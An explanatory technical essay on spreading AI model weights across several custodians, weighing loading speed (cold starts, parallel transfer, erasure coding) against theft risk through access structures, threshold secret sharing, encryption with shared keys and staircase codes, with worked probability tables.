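# Splitting AI model weights and inference across several custodians: speed and the risk of access

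## What is split, where the time goes and what counts as access

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts until the model does its task well. A large language model has billions of them, and a computer that holds them, along with the model's architecture (the plan by which the numbers combine), can run the model. A developer may keep the weights in one place or spread the storing, unlocking or running of the model over several custodians. A custodian is an organisation or separately administered server that holds the weights, a share of them, a key or a running part of the model. Using several custodians can improve speed, because several servers can deliver data faster than one, and security, because a thief may have to break into several places instead of one. However, the easiest way to gain the speed is to put a full copy of the weights on every server, which lets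 a thief steal them by breaking into any one server.

Besides the weights, a thief needs little more than the model's architecture and the computing power to run it, according to a report on securing weights by the American policy research organisation RAND (2024). The report estimated the computing cost at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of a word). The thief avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Many safeguards are built into the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an adversary could remove them and share an unrestricted version.

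RAND counts one leading model, arguably two, that leaked irreversibly, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. With so few recorded cases, any figure for how often a custodian's defences fail is an assumption. Weights are easier to guard than insights about algorithms. A later RAND report notes that developers can centralise weights on secured servers, whereas the insights spread through code, documents and conversation. Splitting weights across custodians gives up some of this advantage, so its benefits must outweigh that loss.

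### From storage to accelerator

A model's size in bytes is its number of parameters (individual weights) times the bytes each one occupies. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026), a study of how the serving program vLLM starts up, gives the example of Qwen-1.8B, whose 1.8 billion parameters at 2 bytes each come to 3.6 GB. Storing each parameter in 8 bits, or 1 byte, would halve that. Leading models are far bigger, and RAND already put them in the terabytes in 2024.

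Before the model can answer anything, its weights must be loaded into the memory of the accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs) that do the arithmetic. The weights start as checkpoint files on a disk, either inside the serving machine or across a network. The machine reads them into its ordinary memory (host memory) and then copies them over a PCIe link into the accelerators' memory.

Transfer speeds differ greatly between storage and the accelerator. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) timed reads of Qwen3-8B, a 16.38 GB model, with no copy left in host memory from an earlier read, and got 34.7 MB/s from a shared network file system and 130 MB/s from local block storage. Once host memory retained the files, both routes gave roughly 10 GB/s. For the last hop, Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured about 55 GB/s into an NVIDIA B300 GPU in its ordinary, non-confidential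 mode. When the hops overlap, the slowest one limits the overall speed. Extra senders therefore help only when the bottleneck is their disks or the network, not when it is the link into the accelerator.

### Three different waits

A cold start means bringing a model into service on a machine that does not yet hold it in accelerator memory. Time to first token is the wait between a request and the beginning of the response, and time per token is the wait for each further piece of text. When a request triggers a cold start, its time to first token includes the entire cold start. For several popular models that were ready to serve, *InstantInfer* (2026) measured a time to first token of 0.08 to 0.81 seconds for a request of length 1,000. When the models were not ready, the cold start made up 99.6 to 99.9% of the total latency. Cold starts are not rare, since providers load seldom-used models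 on demand, add machines during bursts of requests, restart after crashes and reload the entire model whenever they update its weights.

The share of a cold start spent loading the weights is less settled. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, timed six models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on a server that had not run them before. The cold starts took 57 to 85 seconds, and loading the weights took 5 to 11% of that time. For Qwen2.5-7B it took 6.9 of 74.3 seconds, so even an instantaneous transfer would shorten the wait by less than a tenth. Compiling that model took 24.4 seconds, initialising the serving engine took 17.2, and working out how much memory remained for requests in progress took 12.6.

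*Inference for Reasoning Models* reports the reverse for slow storage. Initialisation took about 11 seconds when the files were already in host memory and roughly 18 times as long when they were not, with most of that time spent loading weights. The results probably differ because Kim and colleagues read fairly small models from a fast local drive. Kabakibo and colleagues found that loading time rises in direct proportion to model size, while the serving framework's own start-up takes about the same time for every model, so weight loading should take a larger share of the total for larger models. That share is probably substantial for a model of hundreds of gigabytes, though none of these three studies timed one that large.

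Time per token needs to be considered separately from loading time because it recurs with every token. Splitting only the stored weights does not affect it, but when the running model is split, the custodians must exchange messages to produce each token. If those messages add 20 milliseconds per token, a 500-token answer takes 10 seconds longer, however quickly the model loaded.

### Who can obtain the weights

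Cryptographers describe who can recover a secret by its access structure, which *Hash function based secret sharing scheme designs* (2011) defines as the set of all authorised subsets, meaning the groups of participants that can recover the secret together. An authorised group is minimal if no smaller group within it could recover the secret. For a model, the access structure is the list of groups of custodians that can together obtain the readable weights. If five custodians each hold a full copy, each custodian alone is a minimal group. Under a 3-of-5 threshold, where any three custodians suffice, the minimal groups are the ten possible trios. Under a 5-of-5 rule, the only group is all five custodians.

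Some groups fall between full access and none. *Two-Stage Secret Sharing* (2026) uses two lists: qualified sets, which can recover the secret, and forbidden sets, which learn nothing about it. If a developer cuts a weight file into five plain fragments, no four custodians have the whole model, but each can read a fifth of it. Describing such an arrangement takes two numbers. The threshold k is how many custodians are enough to rebuild the weights, and the collusion bound z is the largest number who can pool what they hold and still learn nothing. For the plain fragments, k is 5 and z is 0. For 3-of-5 secret sharing, which turns the file into shares that reveal nothing until three are combined, k is 3 and z is 2.

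The list can also change depending on whether the weights are at rest on a disk, in transit across a network, or in use, held in memory while the accelerator calculates with them. Encryption protects weights well at rest and in transit. Protecting them in use is harder, because ordinary arithmetic needs the readable numbers. *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019), a report for the US standards institute NIST, describes the same difficulty with cryptographic keys. Splitting a key protects it in storage, but a conventional algorithm takes the whole key as its input, so somebody has to reassemble it first.

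Any machine that holds the complete, readable weights, even briefly, is a reconstruction point. Whoever controls it can obtain the weights without anyone else's help, whatever the storage rules are, so that party belongs in the access structure as a group of one. So does the party that splits the weights, called the "dealer" in cryptography, for as long as it keeps the original. Trusted execution environments, which are hardware-isolated areas meant to keep out even the machine's operator, are one attempt to protect weights in use. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has set out design principles for inference services that use them.

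No way of splitting the weights stops people from learning about a model through its outputs. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists attacks that extract or replicate models through queries to a public interface, through logits (the raw scores behind each choice of token) and through side channels. According to *From Models to Services* by Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), an outside caller can observe response times as well as the text and any probabilities that the service returns. This exposure is narrower than theft of the weights. As RAND points out, an attacker who has to reproduce the weights without a copy still needs the data, computing power and algorithmic improvements that went into training them. The exposure exists however many custodians there are, and an access structure does not measure it.

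### A running example

A model with 400 billion parameters at 8 bits each occupies 400 GB. If each custodian can send 5 GB/s and the receiving host can accept at most 40 GB/s, a single custodian would need 80 seconds to deliver the model. Five custodians, each sending a different fifth simultaneously, would need 16 seconds. Adding more custodians could not reduce the time below 10 seconds because of the host's limit.

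Making delivery five times faster would shorten the user's total wait by a smaller factor. If everything else in the cold start took the 67 seconds that Kim and colleagues measured for their 7-billion-parameter model (a guess, since a larger model may well take longer to compile), the wait would fall from 147 seconds to 83, a saving of a little over two fifths. If the arrangement also added 20 milliseconds to each token, the added delay in a single stream of text would cancel out the 64 seconds saved after 3,200 tokens.

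For the risk, suppose that an attacker breaches each custodian with probability p over some fixed period, and that the breaches are independent, which is optimistic for custodians that run the same software. The chance of breaching at least k of n custodians is

P(compromise) = Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j),

where C(n, j) counts the ways of choosing j custodians out of n. With full copies k is 1, and the formula shortens to 1 − (1 − p)^n. When every custodian is necessary it becomes p^n. Availability follows the same pattern. If each custodian is up with probability a, also independently, the weights are out of reach whenever fewer than k are up:

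P(unavailable) = Σ (from j = 0 to k − 1) C(n, j) · a^j · (1 − a)^(n − j).

With p at 5% and a at 99%, the results are:

| Arrangement | Chance of compromise | Share of time unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 5% | 1% |
| Five full copies (1-of-5) | 22.6% | 0.00000001% |
| 2-of-5 threshold | 2.3% | 0.000005% |
| 3-of-5 threshold | 0.12% | 0.001% |
| 4-of-5 threshold | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 5-of-5 threshold | 0.00003% | 4.9% |

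Five full copies almost never fail together, but they make a compromise more than four times as likely as a single custodian does. The 5-of-5 rule makes a compromise less likely than with a single custodian but an outage more likely. A 3-of-5 threshold does better than a single custodian on both measures, so it serves as the reference case. However, the two columns are not directly exchangeable. Brandão and colleagues distinguish reliability, the probability of never failing a security goal, from availability, the proportion of time during which a goal is met. Secrecy is a matter of reliability because a leak, unlike an outage, is permanent.

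A threshold is not automatically safer than a single holder, either. Brandão and colleagues caution that sharing a secret widens the attack surface to all the shares, and that a low threshold can make an attack easier than if the secret were undivided, even if the custodians have independent weaknesses. The formula supports this, since a 2-of-5 rule improves on one custodian only while p stays below about 13%.

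These figures leave out the receiving host. If the host assembles the readable weights and has its own independent 5% chance of a breach, the total risk for the 3-of-5 threshold rises from 0.12% to 5.1%. The total is 9.8% for one custodian plus the host, and 26.5% for five full copies plus the host. Threshold storage still helps, but nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the host, and adding custodians cannot reduce that risk.

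The test for each arrangement is therefore whether an added server raises speed without adding a group that can obtain the weights. A sixth full copy fails because it gives one more custodian all the weights. A sixth share also fails if the threshold stays at three, because the number of trios that can obtain the weights doubles from 10 to 20, and the chance of compromise rises from 0.12% to 0.22%. If the developer moves to a 4-of-6 threshold at the same time, and the custodians destroy their old shares, the new server adds no such group. Any four of the six custodians include at least three of the original five, who could already have obtained the weights.

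## Loading weights from several servers at once

When several servers hold a model, a receiving host can ask each of them for a different range of bytes and put the pieces together in its own memory. If s servers each send b gigabytes per second, the host can accept B gigabytes per second, and the model occupies M gigabytes, then

transfer time = M / min(s·b, B).

In the running example, M is 400, b is 5 and B is 40. Adding a second server cuts the loading time by 40 seconds, but the fifth cuts it by only 4 seconds and the eighth by only 1.4. Eight servers fill the host's link, so a ninth would not reduce it further.

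Five servers that each store and send a different fifth of the model deliver it in the same 16 seconds as five servers that each store all of it. Loading from plain fragments is therefore as fast as loading from full copies, and it prevents any one custodian from obtaining the whole model, although the host that assembles the fragments can still obtain it.

The pieces can also stay on separate machines. Lou, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Swift Serverless LLM Cold Starts with ParaServe*, describe a system in which up to four servers each fetch a different group of the model's layers into their own GPUs. A request then passes from one server to the next. No machine has to receive the whole model at first, so there is no shared receiving link to saturate. They predict the time to first token as roughly

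queueing and start-up + (M/s) · max(1/b_i + 1/p_i) + prompt processing + s · (time per message),

where b_i is the network speed of server i and p_i is the speed of its link into the GPU. The formula takes the maximum because no answer can appear until the slowest server has loaded its part. Lou and colleagues stopped at four servers because more brought little further gain. ParaServe still made cold starts up to 4.7 times faster, which is more than four servers could achieve by dividing the transfer alone. The rest came from fetching weights while the container and software libraries were still starting.

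### Costs that more servers do not remove

In the running example, going from five servers to eight cuts the total wait only from 83 seconds to 77 if starting processes, allocating memory and compiling the model still take 67 seconds.

Kim and colleagues noticed that, when starting a model, every server repeats work whose result is the same on all of them, such as compiling the model, and work that does not depend on the model, such as importing software libraries. In their system, CAIRN, the first server to start a model saves the results in a pool of memory that the other servers can read. Each server also keeps a process waiting with its libraries already loaded. Cold starts took 11 to 21 seconds instead of 57 to 85, although the test emulated two servers on a single machine.

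Most of that improvement needed no extra access to the weights. For Qwen2.5-7B, reusing 34 MB of compiled code saved 27.2 seconds, and reusing a 748-byte description of the model saved another 10. Each saved more time than the 6.9 seconds originally spent loading the weights. A developer could give every server these files without giving it the weights, though the files probably reveal something about the architecture. However, CAIRN also puts one copy of the weights in the shared pool, where every attached server can read it, so each of those servers belongs in the access structure as a group of one.

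Better loading software can also provide some of the speedup of an additional server. When Kabakibo and colleagues compared three ways of loading weights into vLLM on one machine, the fastest took roughly 53 to 60% as long as the default. That saves nearly as much time as a second server would, without adding another holder of the weights.

The inefficiency can be much worse for a very large model. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on a rack of NVIDIA GB300 GPUs. Each of four GPUs had to receive 217 GB, which its link to host memory could carry in about 1.2 seconds. Two existing loaders took 45 and 67 seconds, even with the files already in host memory, because they handled the model as tens of thousands of separate arrays, and small transfers leave much of a fast link's capacity unused. Zhu and colleagues arranged the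 weights as one continuous block, which cut the time for this step to 2.1 seconds.

Extra servers can also add a delay. GPUs on different machines have to set up a group before they can exchange data through NCCL, NVIDIA's standard communication library, and Zhu and colleagues found that this took 10 to 110 seconds. One step of the setup alone took 11.9 seconds for a group of 20 processes. In the running example, a delay that long would cancel about half of the 24 seconds gained by going from two servers to five. FlashBoot avoids this setup by letting one machine map another's GPU memory directly, which takes about 10 milliseconds.

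### How current systems spread the work

Until recently the usual baseline was ServerlessLLM (2024), which speeds up loading by caching models in each server's own memory. This helps only when the server has already cached the requested model. In *BLITZSCALE*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) replayed a real workload, and 20 to 46% of its loads missed the cache. Newer systems instead fetch the weights from other machines over the fast network that already connects the GPUs.

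FlashBoot can start a model from disk on several machines or copy one that is already running. To start from disk, each of N machines reads a different Nth of the file and copies it to the correct position in GPU memory. The machines then form a ring, and each copies the pieces it lacks from a single neighbour. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the disk read fell from about 60 seconds on one machine to 25 on two, 15 on four and 5.7 on eight. The exchange around the ring ran at about 735 GB/s per GPU however many machines took part. *InstantInfer* similarly divides the reading among GPUs. Each GPU reads a segment of every chunk, and the GPUs then assemble the whole over the links between them.

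When many machines copy weights from one running model, they can saturate the sender rather than the receiver. Zhu and colleagues measured 825 GB/s with a single receiver. When eight machines copied from the same source, each got about 105 GB/s and needed 2.1 seconds. The researchers then arranged the machines in a chain, so that each one passed the weights to the next in 256 MB pieces while still receiving the rest. All eight had the model in about 0.32 seconds.

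These times cover only moving the weights, and they come from links inside one rack. Connections between separate organisations would be much slower. At the 5 GB/s of the running example, even a perfect chain would take at least 80 seconds to fill its first machine.

*λScale* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lets machines answer requests before any of them has the whole model. It splits the model into b blocks, and each machine forwards the blocks it has received while the rest are still arriving. Sending the whole model from one source to N machines takes b + ⌈log₂ N⌉ − 1 steps. With 16 blocks and 8 machines, it takes 18 steps, only an eighth longer than supplying one machine.

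If several machines already have the model, λScale makes them send the blocks in different orders. With two sources and four blocks, for example, one source begins with blocks 1 and 2, and the other with blocks 3 and 4. After two steps, a machine receiving from the first source and a machine receiving from the second hold the complete model between them and can start answering requests together. With k sources and b blocks, the first working combination is ready after b/k steps. For a Llama-2 model with 13 billion parameters, throughput began to rise after about 0.25 seconds with four sources, compared with 1.2 seconds with one. Once a machine has every block, it stops sharing the work and serves requests alone.

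BlitzScale keeps a central record of which GPUs and host memories hold each model. When demand rises, a planner chooses the sources and links the new machines in chains, avoiding connections that are busy with requests. If the machines at both ends have four GPUs, each source GPU sends a quarter of the weights. The receiving GPUs then exchange their quarters over much faster internal links, so the transfer takes a quarter of the time.

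While the new machine is still loading, it runs the layers it already has and sends the intermediate results back to the overloaded machine. If it takes over one layer of a seven-layer model, the overloaded machine has only six left to run, and its throughput rises by a sixth. Zhang and colleagues started six instances of a 24-billion-parameter model in 1.2 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds when each machine loaded the model from its own host memory.

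That result differs from the cold starts of a minute or more that Kim and colleagues measured mostly because the two teams used different serving software. Zhang and colleagues wrote their platform in Rust and C++ and report that, with suitable optimisation, start-up work other than loading weights became negligible. Kim and colleagues used vLLM, which imports large Python libraries and compiles each model. Parallel loading can therefore remove a much larger share of the wait on a platform with little other start-up work than on an unmodified one.

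### Who holds the weights after a fast load

Every machine that finishes loading in FlashBoot, λScale or BlitzScale holds a full readable copy of the weights, so each one is a reconstruction point. If eight such machines each had an independent 5% chance of being breached, the chance of at least one breach would be 34%.

The machines also can't be assumed to be independent. FlashBoot works only among machines that run as the same user on a shared memory channel. Any of these machines can use a 64-byte handle to read the source's GPU memory without the source approving the request. An attacker who took over the shared account could probably read the weights from any machine in the group. The rack is therefore closer to one custodian with many machines than to several custodians. Separate organisations could not join such a group without giving one another the weights.

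Some designs put only part of the model on each machine, sometimes only temporarily. During a λScale transfer, the receiving machines hold only some of the blocks, but this lasts about a second. A ParaServe server holds only its own layers until it either shuts down or fetches the others in the background. It fetches them because passing requests between servers slows each token. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a more lasting restriction in a system for reinforcement learning, where training machines repeatedly send updated weights to machines that generate text. Several senders write only the parts that each receiving GPU needs, rather than broadcasting everything. If the model's expert layers are divided among e GPUs, each one receives about e times less data. This saves time and reduces how much could leak from any one GPU, though one operator would normally control all of them.

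Faster loading can also reduce the number of copies of the weights. ServerlessLLM caches more copies as more hosts serve a model, while BlitzScale needs at most one copy in host memory because any other machine can fetch it quickly. BlitzScale also shuts down surplus instances after less than a second of low demand. Zhang and colleagues did both to save memory and GPU time, but as a result fewer machines also hold the weights at a typical moment. The security improvement is limited, because an attacker who controls a machine that is allowed to fetch the model can still fetch it.

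### Stragglers and spare fragments

So far we have assumed that every server sends its piece at a steady speed. In practice, one may be busy or have a congested connection, and a host that needs all five fragments has to wait for the slowest. If the servers hold full copies, the host can request a slow server's remaining bytes from a faster one, but this doesn't work with plain fragments because no other server has the missing piece.

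Erasure coding gives fragments some of the same flexibility. It turns a file into n fragments, any k of which can rebuild it. The simplest version adds one spare fragment. A developer divides the 400 GB model into four 100 GB fragments, and a fifth server stores their parity, in which each bit records whether the four corresponding bits contain an odd number of ones. If one of the four original fragments is late, the host can calculate it from the other three and the parity.

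Reed–Solomon codes extend this to any number of spares by treating the data as the coefficients of a polynomial. Each server stores the polynomial's value at a different point, and any k values determine a polynomial with k coefficients.

*GhostServe* (2026) applies both kinds of code to language models, though it protects the stored state of ongoing conversations rather than the weights. A direct implementation in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, spent so much time accessing memory that the system needed custom GPU code. This overhead should be smaller for weights. They change rarely, so the developer can encode them in advance, and with simple parity the host has to decode only if an original fragment is late.

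*On the Delay-Storage Trade-off in Content Download from Coded Distributed Storage Systems* (2013) analyses how coded storage affects waiting time. A request goes to all n disks at once and finishes when any k have been read. In one example, 50% more storage shortens the response time both for each disk and overall.

To calculate the wait, one needs an assumption about delays. Bitar, Parag and El Rouayheb (2018), in *Minimizing Latency for Secure Coded Computing Using Secret Sharing via Staircase Codes*, use a shifted exponential distribution, in which every job takes a constant time c plus a random time with mean 1/λ. These values apply to the whole file, and both parts shrink in proportion when a server handles only a kth of it. The random part has no memory, meaning that having waited already tells the host nothing about how much longer a server will take. With n servers running, the first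 therefore finishes its random part after 1/(nλ) on average, the next after a further 1/((n − 1)λ), and so on. Adding the first k of these terms and dividing by k for the smaller fragments gives

mean wait = [c + (H_n − H_(n−k))/λ] / k,

where H_n is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, and H_0 is 0. This is their formula for secret sharing with the collusion bound set to zero, so it includes no secrecy.

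The table applies it to five servers with c and λ both equal to 1. The last column assumes that a single server takes 80 seconds on average, half of it constant and half random. It ignores the host's 40 GB/s limit, which the five servers together could briefly exceed.

| Fragments needed (k) | Size of each | Total stored | Mean wait | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 GB | 2,000 GB | 1.20 | 48 s |
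| 2 | 200 GB | 1,000 GB | 0.73 | 29 s |
| 3 | 133 GB | 667 GB | 0.59 | 24 s |
| 4 | 100 GB | 500 GB | 0.57 | 23 s |
| 5 | 80 GB | 400 GB | 0.66 | 26 s |

Waiting for all five servers is slower than waiting for any four, even though the fragments are smaller. At k = 1, every server starts sending the entire file and the host uses the first copy to finish, which wastes most of the servers' combined capacity. Loading from full copies would take less than 48 seconds if the host requested a different part from each server and reassigned parts during the transfer.

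The best k, the number of fragments needed to rebuild the weights, depends on how variable the servers are. With five servers, waiting for all of them is fastest once the constant part of the delay is more than about 2.7 times the average random part. At perfectly steady speeds, needing only four of the five fragments makes loading slower, because each fragment is then 100 GB instead of 80 GB and takes 20 seconds to arrive instead of 16.

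The result also assumes that random delays shrink as the fragments get smaller. Delays from a slow connection may well shrink, but time spent in a busy server's queue may not. If the random part stayed the same size while the constant part shrank, the mean wait would be 0.95 for k = 2, 1.53 for k = 4 and 2.48 for k = 5. Bitar and colleagues tested their delay model on Amazon's cloud, where a more flexible code running on four workers reduced the mean wait by 59%. The model had predicted 66%, so it is a reasonable guide for that kind of work, but they timed calculations rather than the delivery of weights.

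Real delays can also have longer tails. *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* (2025) considers a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of waiting longer than t is (x/t)^α, where x is the shortest possible wait. With α = 2, one server in a hundred takes more than ten times the minimum. If two servers hold the same fragment and their delays are independent, both will be that late only one time in ten thousand. With coding, the number of spare fragments need only grow in proportion to the square root of n to keep the expected wait within a fixed multiple of x. Spares help less when servers slow down together, for example because they share a network connection.

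Replication and coding carry different risks of theft, even when they use the same amount of storage. Suppose ten custodians store 80 GB each. If they hold two copies of each of five plain fragments, a thief needs one custodian from each pair that shares a fragment, so 32 minimal groups can rebuild the model. If they hold ten coded fragments, any five of which suffice, 252 minimal groups can. With a 5% chance of breach for each custodian, a thief's chance of rebuilding the model is about 0.0009% with replication and 0.006% with coding. Coding tolerates more combinations of late custodians because more groups can supply the whole model, but a thief can use any of those groups too.

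With five custodians, adding the parity fragment means that any four of them can supply the full weights, whereas before all five were needed. Under the same assumptions as before, this saves about three seconds on average but makes a compromise of the stored weights nearly a hundred times as likely, although the chance is still only 0.003%.

Partial exposure is much more likely than complete theft. A thief has a 22.6% chance of breaching at least one of the five custodians, the same as if each held a full copy. Four custodians hold original fragments, and breaching any one of them exposes a readable quarter of the weights. Its value depends on which part of the model it contains. The parity fragment cannot be read directly as weights, but it still carries information about them, so the collusion bound z is zero. Raising z requires mixing random data into the fragments, which makes each one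 larger for the same k and increases loading time.

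## Secret sharing of stored weights

Secret sharing mixes random numbers into the data so that each custodian's share looks like noise on its own. Shamir introduced the standard method in *How to Share a Secret* (1979), mainly to protect cryptographic keys. His opening example is a cabinet that should open only when at least six of eleven scientists are present. This would take 462 ordinary padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. With Shamir's method, each scientist needs only one share.

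### One weight, five custodians

Suppose that one weight of a model is the number 7, and that any three of five custodians should be able to recover it. The dealer picks two random numbers, say 6 and 2, and forms the polynomial

q(x) = 7 + 6x + 2x².

All the arithmetic is modulo 13, so the dealer keeps only the remainder after dividing by 13. Custodian 1 receives q(1), custodian 2 receives q(2) and so on, which gives the five shares 2, 1, 4, 11 and 9. The weight is q(0), which nobody receives.

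Three points determine a quadratic, so any three custodians can work out q(0). For the first three, the calculation comes to

weight = 3·q(1) − 3·q(2) + q(3) = 6 − 3 + 4 = 7.

Other trios use different multipliers. Custodians 1, 3 and 5 compute 10·2 + 2·4 + 2·9 = 46, which also leaves a remainder of 7.

Suppose a thief has only the first two shares, 2 and 1. The formula becomes weight = 3 + q(3), and q(3) could be any number from 0 to 12. Each possibility gives a different weight, so the thief can't rule out any of the 13 values. If they were equally likely before the theft, they still are, because exactly one pair of random numbers would have produced the stolen shares for each weight (for a weight of 0, the pair is 10 and 5), and the dealer was as likely to pick that pair as any other. No amount of computing power would help the thief, which is why cryptographers call this perfect secrecy.

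Secrecy depends on the remainders. In ordinary arithmetic with non-negative random numbers, q(1) would be 15, and custodian 1 would know that the weight was at most 15.

Shamir advised breaking long data into short blocks and sharing each one separately. For a model file, the natural block is a byte, with arithmetic defined on the 256 values a byte can take. Each byte of the weights then becomes one byte in every share. The 400 GB model in the running example needs 400 billion polynomials, one per byte, and 800 GB of random numbers, which the dealer must not reuse.

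A developer would probably generate that much randomness by expanding a short random seed. Krawczyk pointed out in *Secret Sharing Made Short* (1993) that the secrecy is then no longer perfect, because it depends on nobody being able to predict the generator's output. The seed also becomes as sensitive as the weights, because anyone who has it can recompute the random numbers and subtract them from a single share to recover the weights. In the small example, 2 − 6 − 2 = −6, which is 7 modulo 13. So the dealer has to destroy the seed along with its working copies.

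A 3-of-5 arrangement has the form n = 2k − 1, which Shamir recommended because it protects against both loss and theft. The weights can be recovered after any two shares are destroyed, and they stay secret even if a thief then obtains two of the remaining three. Shamir also noted that some participants can hold more than one share. A developer could keep two shares at its own site and give one to each of three outside custodians, so that it needs only one custodian's help to load the model. However, a thief who stole the developer's two shares would also need only one more.

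### Why the shares are so large

In the small example, a thief with two shares could turn each possible third share into a different weight. The same must hold in any perfectly secret scheme. Every secret remains possible until the last share determines which one is correct, so that share must have at least as many possible values as the secret. If nothing in a 400 GB file is predictable, each share must therefore be at least 400 GB.

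The five custodians together store 2,000 GB. The host needs three shares, or 1,200 GB, to load the model. Three custodians sending 5 GB/s each deliver these shares in 80 seconds, which is no faster than loading one full copy from one server.

The host can load the weights somewhat faster by using all five custodians. Because the dealer shared each byte separately, the host can use custodians 1, 2 and 3 for one block of the file, custodians 2, 3 and 4 for the next, and so on. Each custodian then sends 240 GB, and the transfer takes 48 seconds. Plain fragments from the same five servers take 16 seconds to load, so perfect secrecy still triples the loading time.

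The size requirement loosens if the collusion bound z is allowed to fall further below the threshold k. Bitar and El Rouayheb (2015), in *Staircase Codes for Secret Sharing with Optimal Communication and Read Overheads*, give the general rule: the secret can be at most k − z times as large as a share. The reasoning is the same as before. If z shares reveal nothing, the other k − z shares in a group that can rebuild the file must carry all of it. For a model of M gigabytes,

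share size ≥ M / (k − z).

### Smaller shares that leak

The polynomial in the small example can carry more than one weight. Suppose the 6 is a second weight instead of a random number, and the 2 is still random. The custodians receive the same five shares as before, and any three can now recover both weights. One custodian still learns nothing, because the random term hides both weights. Cryptographers call this a ramp scheme. With k = 3 and z = 1, each share is half the size of the file.

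In the running example, each custodian stores 200 GB. Three custodians deliver the model in 40 seconds, and all five deliver it in 24 seconds by taking turns as before.

However, two custodians who combine their shares can learn something about the weights. From the shares 2 and 1 they can compute 4·2 − 1 = 7, so they know that three times the first weight plus twice the second leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 13. Only 13 of the 169 possible pairs satisfy this. If they already know one weight, they can calculate the other.

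Krawczyk objected to ramp schemes for this reason, arguing that it is easy to measure how much information leaks but not how much the leaked information matters. This is a problem for model weights. Equations that link pairs of unknown weights may be of little use to a thief who has no other information. But if the developer built the model from a public one and left many of its weights unchanged, a thief could use those weights to solve for others. Under the running example's 5% assumption, a thief has a 2.3% chance of breaching at least two of the five custodians, which is enough to obtain such equations, and a 0.12% chance of obtaining everything.

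Ramp schemes are still used where efficiency matters. *NOMAI* (2026) uses one for federated learning with private weights, in which several parties train a model together. It packs several values into each polynomial so that one operation on the shares acts on all of them. Each secret is the polynomial's value at a different point rather than a coefficient, but the effect on share size is the same.

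### Encrypting the weights and sharing only the key

If the 7, the 6 and the 2 are all weights, the polynomial contains no random numbers and is the same Reed–Solomon code as in the previous section. Computer scientists also call this information dispersal when they use it to spread a file over several servers. Each piece is a third the size of the file, the smallest size that still lets any three pieces rebuild it, but every piece leaks information about the file.

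Krawczyk found a way to keep the small pieces and stop the leak. The dealer

1. encrypts the weights with a random key,
2. disperses the encrypted file into five pieces, any three of which can rebuild it,
3. splits the key, and only the key, with Shamir's scheme, and
4. gives each custodian one piece of the file and one share of the key.

To load the model, the host collects three pieces and three key shares, rebuilds the encrypted file and the key, and decrypts the file. Each custodian stores 133 GB plus a key share, which is 32 bytes for a 256-bit key. Three custodians deliver the model in 27 seconds and five in 16, the same times as for plain fragments. Krawczyk illustrated the storage saving with the same case of five servers and a threshold of three, where the servers together store 66% more than the original file, instead of 400% more with ordinary secret sharing.

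Together, two custodians hold two thirds of the encrypted file and two shares of the key. Those two shares reveal nothing about the key, and without the key the encrypted data are useless to anyone who can't break the cipher. Krawczyk proved that any efficient way to learn about the secret from what two custodians hold would also be an efficient way to break the cipher.

This scheme's shares can be below the size bound for perfect secrecy because its secrecy is only computational. A thief with two pieces could try every possible key until the result looked like model weights, but there are 2²⁵⁶ keys, which is far too many. Someone could still copy the pieces now and decrypt them years later after finding a weakness in the cipher. Shares with perfect secrecy would not have this risk.

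Perfect secrecy is hard to preserve in practice. Shares have to cross a network to reach the host, and an eavesdropper near the host could record all of them, so the custodians would encrypt them in transit. From then on, the secrecy of the weights depends on a cipher. Krawczyk made this argument too, and it seems right for model weights, which probably lose much of their value within a few years as better models appear. His scheme also makes transmission easier to protect, since only the short key shares need a private channel.

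He did note one disadvantage of sharing a key instead of the data. Anyone who rebuilds the key can open everything the dealer encrypted with it, including earlier and later files. A developer should therefore choose a new key for each version of a model. Ordinary encrypted copies also raise the question of who may rebuild the key and under what conditions, which the next section discusses.

Storage companies adopted this approach before cryptographers had fully analysed it. *Robust Computational Secret Sharing and a Unified Account of Classical Secret-Sharing Goals* (Bellare and Rogaway, 2007) mentions products from Cleversafe and Security First, and notes that nobody had yet formally defined what such systems should achieve when some servers return false data.

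### Staircase codes

A developer who insists on perfect secrecy can still shorten the transfer. When three custodians recover the 7 in the small example, they could also solve for the random numbers 6 and 2, so the host receives three numbers for every weight it wants. Staircase codes, which Bitar and El Rouayheb introduced, avoid part of this waste by letting the host leave some of the random data unread when more custodians than the threshold respond.

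Bitar and colleagues illustrate the idea with three workers, any two of whom can recover a secret while one alone learns nothing. The dealer splits the secret into halves A₁ and A₂ and generates random blocks R₁ and R₂ of the same size. The arithmetic is modulo 5.

| | Custodian 1 | Custodian 2 | Custodian 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the share | A₁ + A₂ + R₁ | A₁ + 2A₂ + 4R₁ | A₁ + 3A₂ + 4R₁ |
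| Second half of the share | R₁ + R₂ | R₁ + 2R₂ | R₁ + 3R₂ |

If all three custodians respond, the host reads only the first half of each share, a total of 1.5 times the size of the secret. It then solves three equations for A₁, A₂ and R₁. If only two respond, it reads both shares in full, a total of twice the size of the secret. It solves the second halves for R₁ and R₂, subtracts the R₁ terms from the first halves, and solves the remaining two equations for A₁ and A₂.

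A single custodian still learns nothing about the secret. The first half of its share is the secret masked by R₁, and the second half is R₁ masked by R₂, so the custodian can't use one half to unmask the other.

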